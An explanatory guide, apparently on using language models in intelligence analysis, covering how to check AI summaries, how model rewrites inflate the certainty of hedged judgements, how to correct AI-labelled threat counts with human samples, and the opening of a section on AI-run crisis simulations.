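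The checker can also miss an error because it uses the same evidence as the writer. If the search step retrieves a report that a later one corrected, both models will work from the outdated version, and the checker will rightly conclude that the summary matches it. A checker that runs its own search of the full collection has a better chance of finding the correction. Giving the checker only the claim and the sources, without the writer's reasoning, also helps, since a persuasive explanation could lead it to the same conclusion.

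A model does not always grade its own writing generously. In *CyberThreat-Eval*, GPT-4o graded all the written explanations, including its own, and gave its own descriptions of attackers very low scores. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4o agreed with human experts over 95% of the time on about 100 articles. But they had revised its instructions over two rounds in response to those experts, so agreement on new articles could be lower.

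### How many claims to check

When a reviewer can't check every claim in a summary, they should check all the claims that the conclusion depends on and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random because people who choose for themselves tend to pick claims that are easy to look up.

Errors can remain even if a random sample of claims contains none. If 5% of all claims were wrong, 60 randomly chosen claims would all be correct with probability 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%. So 60 correct claims make an error rate much above 5% unlikely, but they are compatible with any lower rate. At a 5% error rate, a 40-claim report would contain two errors on average.

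If a reviewer checks n claims and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 claims with no errors. For 60 claims, finding one error instead of none raises the upper limit from about 5% to nearly 8%.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only four out of five, finding no errors in 60 claims is consistent with an error rate as high as about 6%. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Because errors cluster, 60 claims from two reports provide less information about a tool than one claim from each of 60 reports. The sample comes from the summaries, so it can't measure omissions. To measure those, the reviewer needs to take a separate random sample of important facts from the sources and look for each one in the summary.

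## Preserving uncertainty when reports are rewritten and combined

A summary can keep every fact in its sources and still mislead if it changes how certain those facts sound. If a source says "the *Corvina* may be bound for Tarsk" and the summary says "the *Corvina* is bound for Tarsk", a hurried reviewer might miss the change because the ship and port are the same, but a commander deciding whether to send a patrol boat would treat the two statements differently. This certainty distortion can happen whenever a person or a model rewrites a report. Combining reports creates a related problem, because a conclusion that depends on three uncertain judgements all being right is usually less certain than any one of them.

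### How likely and how confident

Analysts use estimative language, such as "likely" or "almost certainly", to state how probable a judgement is. ODNI's Directive 203 gives American intelligence analysts two sets of such terms and assigns the same percentages to both.

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
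| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets, and a report that mixes them must explain that the paired terms mean the same thing. "Possible", "may" and "could" are not on the scale.

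Likelihood is about the event, while confidence is about the basis for the judgement, including the quality and number of sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has watched a ferry for a year and someone who knows nothing about it might both give it a roughly even chance of sailing on Sunday, the first with high confidence and the second with low confidence. One more report would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a lot, so a decision-maker who has time can treat low confidence as a reason to wait.

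Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst would write, "The *Corvina* is probably bound for Tarsk. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on hearsay." Shortening a text usually means merging sentences, so a summariser can easily undo this separation. A little trimming then turns "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" into "an attack is highly unlikely", which makes an attack sound less likely than the analyst judged it to be.

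A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University reports that agencies disagreed about the criteria for high, moderate and low confidence, and that senior readers found the ratings confusing. It also argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but not fully separable. For example, "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes no sense with a low confidence rating, because weak evidence can't support near-certainty. As a quick check, a reviewer could query any near-certain judgement that has a low confidence rating.

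### Sherman Kent's "serious possibility"

The idea of a fixed scale goes back to a misunderstanding in 1951. An estimate by American agencies had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". As Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, had about 65% in mind, but the planners had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked his colleagues on the board that had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

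Kent and a colleague drew up a chart with five grades, from "almost certainly not" (about 7%) through "chances about even" to "almost certain" (about 93%). They wanted to reserve the unmodified word "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom Kent calls "poets", objected that the chart gave language a false precision, and he gave up on having it printed in every estimate. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions.

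Official scales also differ. Kent's "probable" covers roughly 63% to 87%, while Directive 203's covers 55% to 80%, so an 85% judgement is "probable" on one and "highly probable" on the other. A model that copies the word from one report into another may therefore change the estimate, so anyone who merges reports from several services or decades needs to know which scale each author used.

### What happens to hedges when a model rewrites them

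In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on certainty distortion. They asked five models to paraphrase each of 397 single-sentence scientific findings or to rewrite it as *The New York Times* might report it. They also asked for a paraphrase or a plain-language version for a patient of each of 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of those sentences contained at least one marker of uncertainty, such as "suggests".

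In one example, a radiologist listed chronic lung disease among the possible explanations for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3, a small open model, paraphrased this as a definite attribution to the disease. A doctor who read only the paraphrase might start treating the patient for the disease.

To measure changes in certainty, the researchers showed another model, GPT-5.4-mini, the original and the rewrite without saying which was which, and asked which text expressed the main finding with greater certainty. They asked twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted contradictory answers as a tie. The table shows the share of rewrites that sounded more certain or less certain than the original.

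| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray report, paraphrase | X-ray report, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

These figures depend on a judgement that people also find hard. When 129 people compared 240 of the pairs, they agreed with one another only weakly. GPT-5.4-mini's judgements correlated better with the group's average than a typical individual's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable but imprecise substitute for a person. The percentages are more useful for comparing tasks than as exact error rates.

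Most models raised certainty about one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray reports. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano made between half and three quarters of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain, while they weakened between 20% and 50% of the most certain ones. Tentative claims were distorted most often, and these are the claims that readers of intelligence most need to recognise.

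Rewriting findings in news style changed their certainty more than paraphrasing did, partly because Claude and Gemini adopted phrases like "scientists have discovered". Journalists' own versions changed certainty in only 24% of cases by the same measure, although those articles drew on other information and had other aims. Asking a model for a punchy briefing might also change certainty, but nobody seems to have measured this.

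Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting in news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than its nano version. When paraphrasing X-ray sentences, Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 27.4% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the eight models tested, did so in 11.1%.

Rates were lower for whole documents. When the models summarized and paraphrased 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the original, and they raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For full X-ray reports, the rate was only 2% to 5%. These numbers are preliminary because the method for matching claims across documents lacks proper validation.

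#### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output five times, and compared every version with the original. Nearly all the change in the scientific findings came in the first round, but the change in the X-ray reports kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the X-ray report sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, and the other models also inflated certainty more as the rounds went on. The share of sentences that became less certain hardly changed, so the later rounds did not correct the earlier ones.

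The growth was still slower than compounding at a constant rate would produce. If each round had inflated 20% of the remaining faithful sentences, Haiku would have reached 67%.

The difference may exist because the X-ray reports started with more markers of uncertainty, 4.8 per 100 words against 1.5 in the scientific findings. Intelligence assessments are also full of hedges, and several people may rewrite one before it reaches a decision-maker, so the results for them would probably be closer to those for the X-ray reports. This is a guess from two kinds of text, since the study included no intelligence reports.

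### Facts that drift in translation

Repeated rewriting can change facts as well as certainty. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. One news item, translated to and from Thai, originally described a lorry driver who was fined after a load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car. In the version produced by the tenth round, a bus was fined. In the version produced by the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

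The researchers split each version into atomic claims and checked them against the original. Translation through French, German or Dutch caused little loss per round, while translation through Thai caused the most. When each round passed through two or four languages and a mix of models, only 5% to 8% of the claims still matched the original after ten rounds. Repeated rephrasing in English also lost facts steadily.

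Intelligence reports aren't translated a hundred times, and the models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about one translation by a leading model in late 2026. The effect of the language is more relevant, and a service that tests its tools on French reports shouldn't assume that they work equally well on Thai ones.

### How models read probability words

A model that combines reports has to interpret their hedges before it can rewrite them. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did, and nearly always agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others somewhat higher numbers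 than people did. When a model writes "an attack is unlikely", a reader may therefore infer a lower probability than the model would assign to that word.

"Possible" was the most problematic term. Models put it at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, and both groups disagreed among themselves. This matters in reports that follow Kent's advice and use "possible" only when the odds are unknown. If a model reads "it is possible that the crates hold weapons" as 50%, it adds an estimate the analyst didn't give, and later calculations may treat that number as the analyst's judgement.

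In a second experiment, each model turned a number into a word and then, in a separate conversation, turned that word back into a number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25. Even 4.5 points can matter, because "roughly even chance" covers only ten points on the official scale. But the models weren't given that scale, and might do considerably better with Directive 203's table in their instructions.

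Earlier models were further from human usage. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 differed from people on 11 of 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's typical reading of "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese, so a hedge can evidently change meaning in translation even when the translation looks correct.

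A model's prior beliefs can also distort how it reports uncertainty. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for headlines about two invented studies, both of which called their finding "probable". The model wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, which matched its beliefs, but mentioned only a "possible link" between vaccines and autism, which did not. In the wider experiment, whether a statement was true affected models' interpretation of the speaker's uncertainty much more than it affected people's.

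That would be worrying in intelligence work, where the most important report may be the surprising one. However, Belem and colleagues found in 2026 that models' beliefs had almost no relationship to the changes the models made when rewriting scientific findings. Belief may affect how a model interprets a hedge without being the main reason that hedges disappear.

### Layering, and the 2002 estimate on Iraq

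People overstated certainty in intelligence reports long before language models existed. The U.S. intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that analysts could reasonably have concluded that Iraq *may* have kept such weapons, but lacked enough information to say that it had them.

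The committee also identified a fault it called "layering": building an assessment mainly on earlier judgements, with little new reporting. It accepted that this is often a useful way to connect evidence. Layering becomes a fault when the new assessment leaves out the uncertainty of the old ones. The estimate's judgement on chemical weapons rested on three layers:

1. The presence of a particular tanker truck was a possible sign of activity related to chemical or biological weapons.
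2. Largely on that basis, analysts judged that Iraq may have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002.
3. Largely on that basis, the estimate judged that Iraq had resumed production and stockpiled as much as 500 tonnes of chemical agent, much of it in the last year.

The third layer left out the "possible" in the first and the "may" in the second. A reader of the estimate would have thought the programme was growing, and could not have known how much that conclusion depended on a truck.

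The way the agencies produced the estimate made this more likely. They had less than three weeks, so the drafters began with language from existing papers, and they skipped the usual review by outside experts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also noted that managers who approve a report often don't read the raw intelligence behind it. An AI system that retrieves last month's assessments to write this month's would repeat this much faster, and its output would give a manager even less reason to suspect that the evidence is old.

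### What three "likely" judgements add up to

Suppose an analyst wants to report that the *Corvina* is taking weapons to Tarsk, where a crane is waiting to unload them. This is right only if the crates hold weapons, the ship is bound for Tarsk, and the crane is for this ship. If each of these three judgements has a 70% chance of being right and they are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ ≈ 34%. On the official scale, each judgement is "likely" but the combined claim is "unlikely", so a summary that uses a single "likely" for the whole sentence would badly overstate the case.

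The words alone are too imprecise for this calculation. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so three "likely" judgments could combine to anything from 17% to 51%, which spans three bands of the scale.

The three judgements may also depend on one another. Suppose they all draw on one source, who has an 80% chance of being reliable. If the source is reliable, each judgement is right 80% of the time, and if not, 30% of the time. Each judgement still has a 70% chance of being right overall, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. But the chance that all three are right is now 0.8 × 0.8³ + 0.2 × 0.3³ ≈ 42%.

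| Relationship between the three judgements | All right | All wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 3% |
| One shared source, as above | 42% | 7% |
| They stand or fall together | 70% | 30% |

This kind of dependence makes it more likely that all three judgements are right, but also that all three are wrong, which may matter more to a commander. Judgements can also be related in the opposite way, so that when one is wrong the others are more likely to be right. If no two were ever wrong at the same time, the chance that all three are right would fall to 10%.

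An analyst therefore has to know what each 70% assumes. Multiplying the figures is correct, even though the judgements are related, if the 70% for the destination assumes that the crates hold weapons, and the 70% chance that the crane is for the *Corvina* assumes that the ship is bound for Tarsk with weapons on board. The 34% is the chance that all three judgements are true. It should not replace the 70% for the cargo, because the crates could hold weapons even if the crane is for another ship.

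No one should multiply two hedges that describe the same doubt. Kent points out that if "we believe" and "likely" each meant 75%, "we believe it is likely" would come to about 56%. He thought writers almost never intend this, and that they usually write "we believe" out of modesty. A model that multiplies every hedge would make a report too doubtful.

### Two reports with one hidden source

Each uncertain judgement added to a story makes the whole story less likely to be true, while independent reports of the same claim make that claim more likely. Circular reporting raises confidence in a claim without justification, because the same claim returns by another route and looks like confirmation. For example, a partner service might read the *Corvina* summary, include "missile parts" in its own digest and send the digest back. If a model paraphrased the claim along the way, the two texts may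 share few words, which makes their common origin harder to spot.

Suppose 100 out of 500 ships like the *Corvina* carry weapons. A typical source reports weapons on 60% of the ships that have them and on 20% of those that don't. That gives 60 correct reports and 80 false ones, so a ship with one report of weapons has a 60 in 140 chance of carrying them, or 43%.

A second, independent source would confirm 36 of the 60 correct reports and only 16 of the 80 false ones, which raises the chance that the first report is correct to 36 out of 52, or 69%. If the second report repeats the first, it confirms all 140 and the chance stays at 43%. Counting the copy as independent confirmation would therefore change "unlikely" to "likely" with no new evidence about the ship.

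Analysts often can't tell whether two reports share a source. If, before reading the second report, there was an even chance that it would repeat the first, the answer is 50%. A strong suspicion of copying therefore removes most of a second report's value, but not all of it.

For example, the claim that all key parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were active rested mainly on reports of mobile production units. Those reports came largely from a single source, a man code-named Curve Ball, to whom American agencies had no direct access. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the CIA did not pass on some of the doubts about its main sources to most biological weapons analysts outside the agency. Those analysts could not have made the correction above, because they didn't know which reports to discount.

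### Instructions and settings that researchers have tested

Telling the model to preserve certainty helps somewhat. Belem and colleagues told the model to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and not change how certain the text sounds. Together, these three instructions cut certainty distortion from 51% to 40% of paraphrased scientific findings and from 64% to 42% of the news versions. The third instruction also removed most of the bias towards greater certainty. About four in ten rewrites still overstated or understated certainty, so the instruction is worth including but can't replace a check.

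In Mohamed and colleagues' translation experiment, facts eroded less at low temperatures, and at almost zero they stabilised after two rounds. Stricter prompts also helped. But at zero temperature, Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion, mostly towards greater certainty, perhaps because the most probable wording of a claim often has no hedge. An agency that lowers the temperature to protect facts should therefore check the hedges more carefully.

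### Safeguards that still need testing

The most promising idea is to store each judgement's probability in a small record, separate from the prose that a model rewrites. Software would copy this record unchanged from one document to the next.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Judgement | The *Corvina* is bound for Tarsk |
| Likelihood | 70% |
| Confidence | Low, because the dock worker heard it from a colleague |
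| Depends on | The colleague's information being current |
| Original report | Dock worker, Port Ansel, 3 May |

The model can then phrase the sentence in any way, and a program can check that the word in the text matches the number. The last two fields also help with layering and circular reporting, because they show which judgements share an assumption or a source.

In the 1970s the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency wondered why his analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do, Marchio recounts in *If the Weatherman Can*. In 1976 the agency tried an early version of separate fields, with percentages for likelihood and letters for confidence in the sources, but it later dropped the pilot, according to NIU. Nobody seems to have published a test of separate fields with AI-written reports. Such fields would stop a model from rewording an estimate, but an analyst could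 still enter a bad one, and a bare 70% can look more precise than the evidence allows.

A number can also lose its caveats when someone copies it elsewhere. Kent's colleagues once had to produce tables based on little more than assumptions, so they printed a red warning across the tables forbidding anyone to use them without the full caveats. The modern equivalent would be software that exports the likelihood only with the confidence and the reason for it.

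A second safeguard is to compare hedges before and after each rewrite. A simple program can flag a dropped "may" or "reportedly", but it will miss subtler changes, such as "found" becoming "discovered", that an AI judge can catch. Belem and colleagues validated such a judge for measuring distortion and suggest using one to reject bad rewrites, but they did not test whether doing so improves the final text. The judge should see the two versions without labels, as it did in their study, and a person should decide the cases where reversing the order changes the judge's answer.

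Finally, each new version should start from the original report, not from the latest summary. If Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased an X-ray report five times, working from the original each time, every version would presumably have about the 20% inflation of a first paraphrase rather than the 40% of a fifth. This follows from how the experiment worked, though nobody appears to have tested it. Returning to the original takes more computing time, and a briefer may not have clearance to see it. It also doesn't prevent layering if the "original" is itself a judgement built on older ones, as the chemical weapons estimate was. In that case the writer has to go back further, to the report about the truck.

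## Correcting counts and trends drawn from AI-read reports

An agency can also use a language model to count threats across thousands of port reports, rather than to summarise one report on the *Corvina*. The model labels each report according to whether it describes a real threat. Software then turns the labels into a monthly threat chart, or feeds them into a statistical model that tests, for example, whether ships with a new owner are more likely to carry weapons. A reader of the chart sees only the totals, which can be badly wrong even when the error rate per report is low.

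### How 2% becomes 6.7%

Suppose 2% of 10,000 reports describe a real threat. The model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Real threat | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model labels 95% of the reports correctly, yet it flags 6.7% of them as threats, more than three times the true share, and about 73% of those flags (490 of 670) are false. There are 49 harmless reports for every real threat, so even a small error rate among the harmless ones produces more false flags than true ones. A program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose a tool for this job.

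An analyst who knows both error rates can recover the true share, p. The share flagged is 0.90p + 0.05(1 − p), so

p = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate) = (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02

This corrects the total, but it doesn't show which 180 of the 670 flags are right.

The answer also depends heavily on the false-flag rate. The formula gives 3.1% if the analyst assumes a rate of 4%, and 0.8% if the analyst assumes 6%. At 7% the result is negative, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. An error in the catch rate matters much less here, since using 80% instead of 90% gives 2.3%.

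### A trend that isn't there

When both error rates stay constant, a chart of flags shows the right direction of change but understates its size. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the flagged share rises by only a quarter, from 6.7% to 8.4%. A changing false-flag rate distorts the trend more. In the table, the catch rate is always 90%.

| Month | True share | False-flag rate | Share flagged | Corrected with January's rates |
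|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| June, same threat, more false flags | 2% | 8% | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| June, threat doubled | 4% | 5% | 8.4% | 4.0% |
| June, threat doubled, fewer false flags | 4% | 3% | 6.5% | 1.7% |

If the false-flag rate rises from 5% to 8% and nothing else changes, the chart shows a 44% increase in the threat. Correcting June's figure with January's error rates makes the false increase even larger, so the threat seems to have nearly tripled. A fall in the false-flag rate can also hide a real doubling of the threat. Differences in error rates can distort comparisons between regions in the same way, for instance if one region's reports are machine-translated.

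Error rates can change for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the subject of the reports. In *Evaluating LLM summarisation in high-risk, public-sector contexts*, GPT-4.1 mini was right in 96% of shoplifting cases but 73% of terrorism cases, so a change in the mix of reports could be mistaken for a change in the threat.

The prompt can also change the error rate. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to predict from short descriptions which of 10,000 bills would pass the US House of Representatives. It wrongly predicted success for 3% of the bills that failed. When they added an instruction to ignore anything that happened after a bill's introduction, that figure rose to 36%. The task was forecasting, not labelling, but few people would expect one added instruction to change the error rate so much.

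The model may also change. Under the Department of War's 30-day target for new models, a chart covering a year could easily combine labels from several.

### What the choice of model and prompt can do

The main studies of this problem come from social science and finance, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one on intelligence reports. The arithmetic applies to any subject, but the error rates measured in those studies don't transfer. Results from intelligence reports would probably also vary with the choice of model and prompt, as they did in those studies.

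Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the models' labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a statistically significant difference that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed one in the opposite direction.

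Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models about 50%. GPT-4o was the best model, but its labels showed a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels failed to show it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. In one task, even highly accurate labels, with an F1 score of 0.93, led to the wrong conclusion half the time, presumably because errors were more common in one of the two groups being compared.

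Someone who wants a particular answer can usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. With only the seven best models, this still happened for about 70%. An analyst who tries several prompts and keeps the one whose chart "looks right" could get a false result this way without intending to deceive anyone.

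The 31% figure is probably too high for clear-cut questions put to late-2026 models. Baumann and colleagues limited answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning, and a tiny change can flip a result between "significant" and "not significant". On the other hand, they removed texts on which the human labellers disagreed, and an agency can't discard its ambiguous reports.

Newer models still disagree with one another. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on thirteen measures, including sentiment and political risk. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for a count of specific details such as names and dates, even though the counting rule was precise. Switching to frontier models reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. The models' confidence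 ratings did not help identify the more dependable scores.

Averaging the seven models made rankings stable enough to meet a conventional standard on ten of the thirteen measures, but levels met it on only five. An average of several models may therefore be more reliable for ranking regions than for counting threats. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a similar problem with levels. When three frontier models rated how exposed jobs are to AI, the highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest. Repeated runs of a single model cannot replace a correction, because even a majority vote among them can give a biased total, as Zhang and Martinez (2025) warn in *From Stochasticity to Signal*.

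### Errors that enter before the labelling

To save money, an agency might have one model summarise each report and another label the summaries. The summariser's mistakes then carry over into the labels. *LLMs and Systematic Measurement Error*, by William Grieser, Anthony Cookson, Maryam Fathollahi and Eshwar Venugopal (revised July 2026), divides these mistakes into omissions and injections, meaning content that the summariser adds. LeCompte (2026) reports in *Distortion/Bias in LLM Summaries of Text* that the four researchers studied both in summaries of American companies' annual risk disclosures and earnings calls from 2005 to 2024. The four models they used, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are small or old now, but the distinction is useful for threat counts because omissions lower the catch rate and injections raise the false-flag rate.

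Suppose the summariser drops the threat from 10% of the reports that contain one and adds a threat to 2% of the others. The labelling model still catches 90% of the threats in the text it reads and wrongly flags 5% of the texts without one. Together, the two models catch 81.5% of real threats and wrongly flag 6.7% of the other reports, so they flag 8.2% of all reports. An analyst who corrects that figure using only the labelling model's rates gets 3.8%, nearly double the true share of 2%. The analyst would make this mistake if the people checking the labels read the summaries instead of the original reports.

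A single summary can contain both kinds of error. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) gives an example from an earnings call by the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented an opportunity as a main source of growth, although nobody could yet quantify it, and left out a warning about older helicopter and missile programmes. Another model made a neutral investment decision from the full source but a positive one from this summary.

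### Correcting the total with a human-labelled sample

Ludwig and colleagues recommend having people label a small random sample and using it to measure and subtract the model's error. For a threat count, the steps are:

1. Write down what counts as a threat, precisely enough for experts to apply it.
2. Run one model with one prompt on all the reports.
3. Draw a random sample and have experts label the original reports, preferably without seeing the model's labels.
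4. Score each label 1 for a threat and 0 for no threat, and subtract the expert's score from the model's. The average difference is the model's estimated error.
5. Subtract that error from the share flagged in the full set.
6. Calculate the margin of error, for instance by redrawing both sets of reports at random many times and repeating the calculation.

Suppose experts find threats in 10 of 500 sampled reports, and the model flagged 34 of the same 500. The model overcounts by 24 in 500, or 4.8 percentage points. Subtracting this from the model's overall figure of 6.7% gives a corrected share of 6.7% − 4.8% = 1.9%.

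The same idea works for a trend or any other linear regression. The analyst estimates the trend in the model's labels, estimates the trend in the model's errors from the human-labelled sample, and subtracts:

corrected trend = trend in labels − trend in errors

In the false trend above, the share of reports flagged rises by 2.9 points between January and June. A large enough sample would show that the model overcounts by about 4.7 points in January and 7.6 points in June, and subtracting these overcounts removes the increase. This correction requires labelled reports from both months. Correcting a monthly chart with 500 labelled reports a month would require 6,000 a year.

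Ludwig and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 US Congressional bills that trained people had already labelled by topic. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and estimated how topics related to facts such as the sponsor's party. A 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the right answer 95% of the time. With GPT-5-nano's uncorrected labels, the typical interval contained it 78% of the time, and for some combinations of topic and prompt, less than 40% of the time. Correction raised the typical figure to 93%. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

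The correction also reduces the temptation to choose a prompt for the result it gives, because corrected results from different prompts are all estimates of the same number. But it works only if the experts' labels are right and the sample is drawn at random from the reports the chart covers. The same model and prompt must also be used for the sample and the full set, so updating either the model or the prompt means starting again.

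Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down to about the intended level, but the share of real differences missed was up to 60 percentage points higher than when human and model labels were simply mixed. Using 1,000 human labels alone gave the fewest wrong conclusions on average, at about 20%. Ludwig and colleagues, by contrast, found that corrected estimates were always closer to the truth on average than estimates from the human sample alone. Some of the disagreement arises because Ludwig and colleagues measured distance from the right answer, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether yes-or-no conclusions were right. The frequency of the thing being counted probably matters too.

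### When the threat is rare

Adding model labels to a human sample improves the estimate only if the labels are accurate enough, which is harder to achieve when the thing being counted is rare. In the 2% example, 500 human labels alone estimate the true share to within about ±1.2 percentage points. Adding the model's labels and correcting them as above widens the margin to about ±1.9 points. The model mislabels 5% of reports, while only 2% contain a threat, so its errors are harder to estimate precisely than the threats themselves. The topics in the test on Congress were more common, each covering between 13% and 28% of the bills.

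The model is still useful for deciding which reports people should read. Suppose experts label 250 flagged reports and 250 unflagged ones, each chosen at random within its group. The estimate is then

0.067 × (share of threats among flagged reports) + 0.933 × (share of threats among unflagged reports)

The margin shrinks to roughly ±0.6 points with the same 500 labels. Uneven sampling like this is valid as long as every report has a known, nonzero chance of selection and the calculation weights each group by its size.

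The estimate of missed threats is still weak because the unflagged reports contain only 20 real threats among 9,330. A sample of 250 will more often than not include none of them. By the 3/n rule for samples without errors, an agency that finds none could still have missed up to about 110 threats. An agency that mainly worries about missed threats needs to read far more unflagged reports, perhaps sampling more heavily from the routes or cargoes that concern it most.

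### When nobody learns the answer

Ludwig and colleagues assume that a careful expert could label each text correctly given enough time. This is reasonable when the label is the topic of a bill. In the *Corvina* case, an expert can decide whether the dock worker's report describes weapons, but can't determine by reading alone whether the crates contain them.

The simplest solution is to count what experts can label. For example, the method can correct a count of "reports that describe a suspected weapons shipment", and the chart's title should use those words. This is not a count of shipments, since five reports may be about the same ship, and all five may be wrong.

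The experts' labels are judgements, so if the chart is supposed to show real threats, the correction will reproduce any error the experts share. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a study of advertising, treats both human and model labels as noisy measurements. Its remedy uses a second, independent human rater and depends on assumptions about how the raters' errors are related. Two analysts from the same office with the same training and briefing on what to expect may not be independent enough.

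Some reports can be checked against the truth, for example when a navy boards a ship. But navies board ships they already suspect, so the results come mostly from flagged reports, and probably from the most convincing ones. An agency that calculated its false-flag rate from boardings alone would make the model look better than it is, and would learn almost nothing about the threats the model missed. Inspecting a few ships at random would solve this where the law and the available patrol boats allow it. Otherwise, the analyst can calculate the total under several plausible error rates and publish the range. If the false-flag rate could be anywhere from 4% to 6%, the 6.7% on the chart corresponds to a true share between 0.8% and 3.1%.

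## Running AI threat simulations and spotting where they go wrong

Planners use simulations to explore what would happen if a navy acted on a threat report, which a corrected count of those reports can't show. Suppose the commander's staff want to know how Tarsk might react if a patrol boat stopped the *Corvina*. They could have language models play both governments for 20 simulated days, repeat the game many times and report how often it ended in fighting.

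A simulation has no source text to check it against, so what counts as an error is less obvious than in a summary. Here, an error is a result that comes from how people built or ran the simulation, not from the situation it is supposed to represent. For example, a war might break out because the designer forgot to let the players negotiate.

### The steps of a run

The designer first writes a scenario that describes the dispute and what has just happened. Players usually see it again on every turn, so a mistake in it can affect every decision they make. If the scenario repeats the false claim that the *Corvina* carries missile parts, both governments will plan around missiles for 20 days. Repeating the game won't expose the mistake, because every run starts from the same text.

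Each player then gets a role, with aims, forces and often a personality. If the designer calls Tarsk's president "reckless", the model will probably open with a reckless move, as Hogan and Brennen's hawks did, and the other side then has to respond to it.

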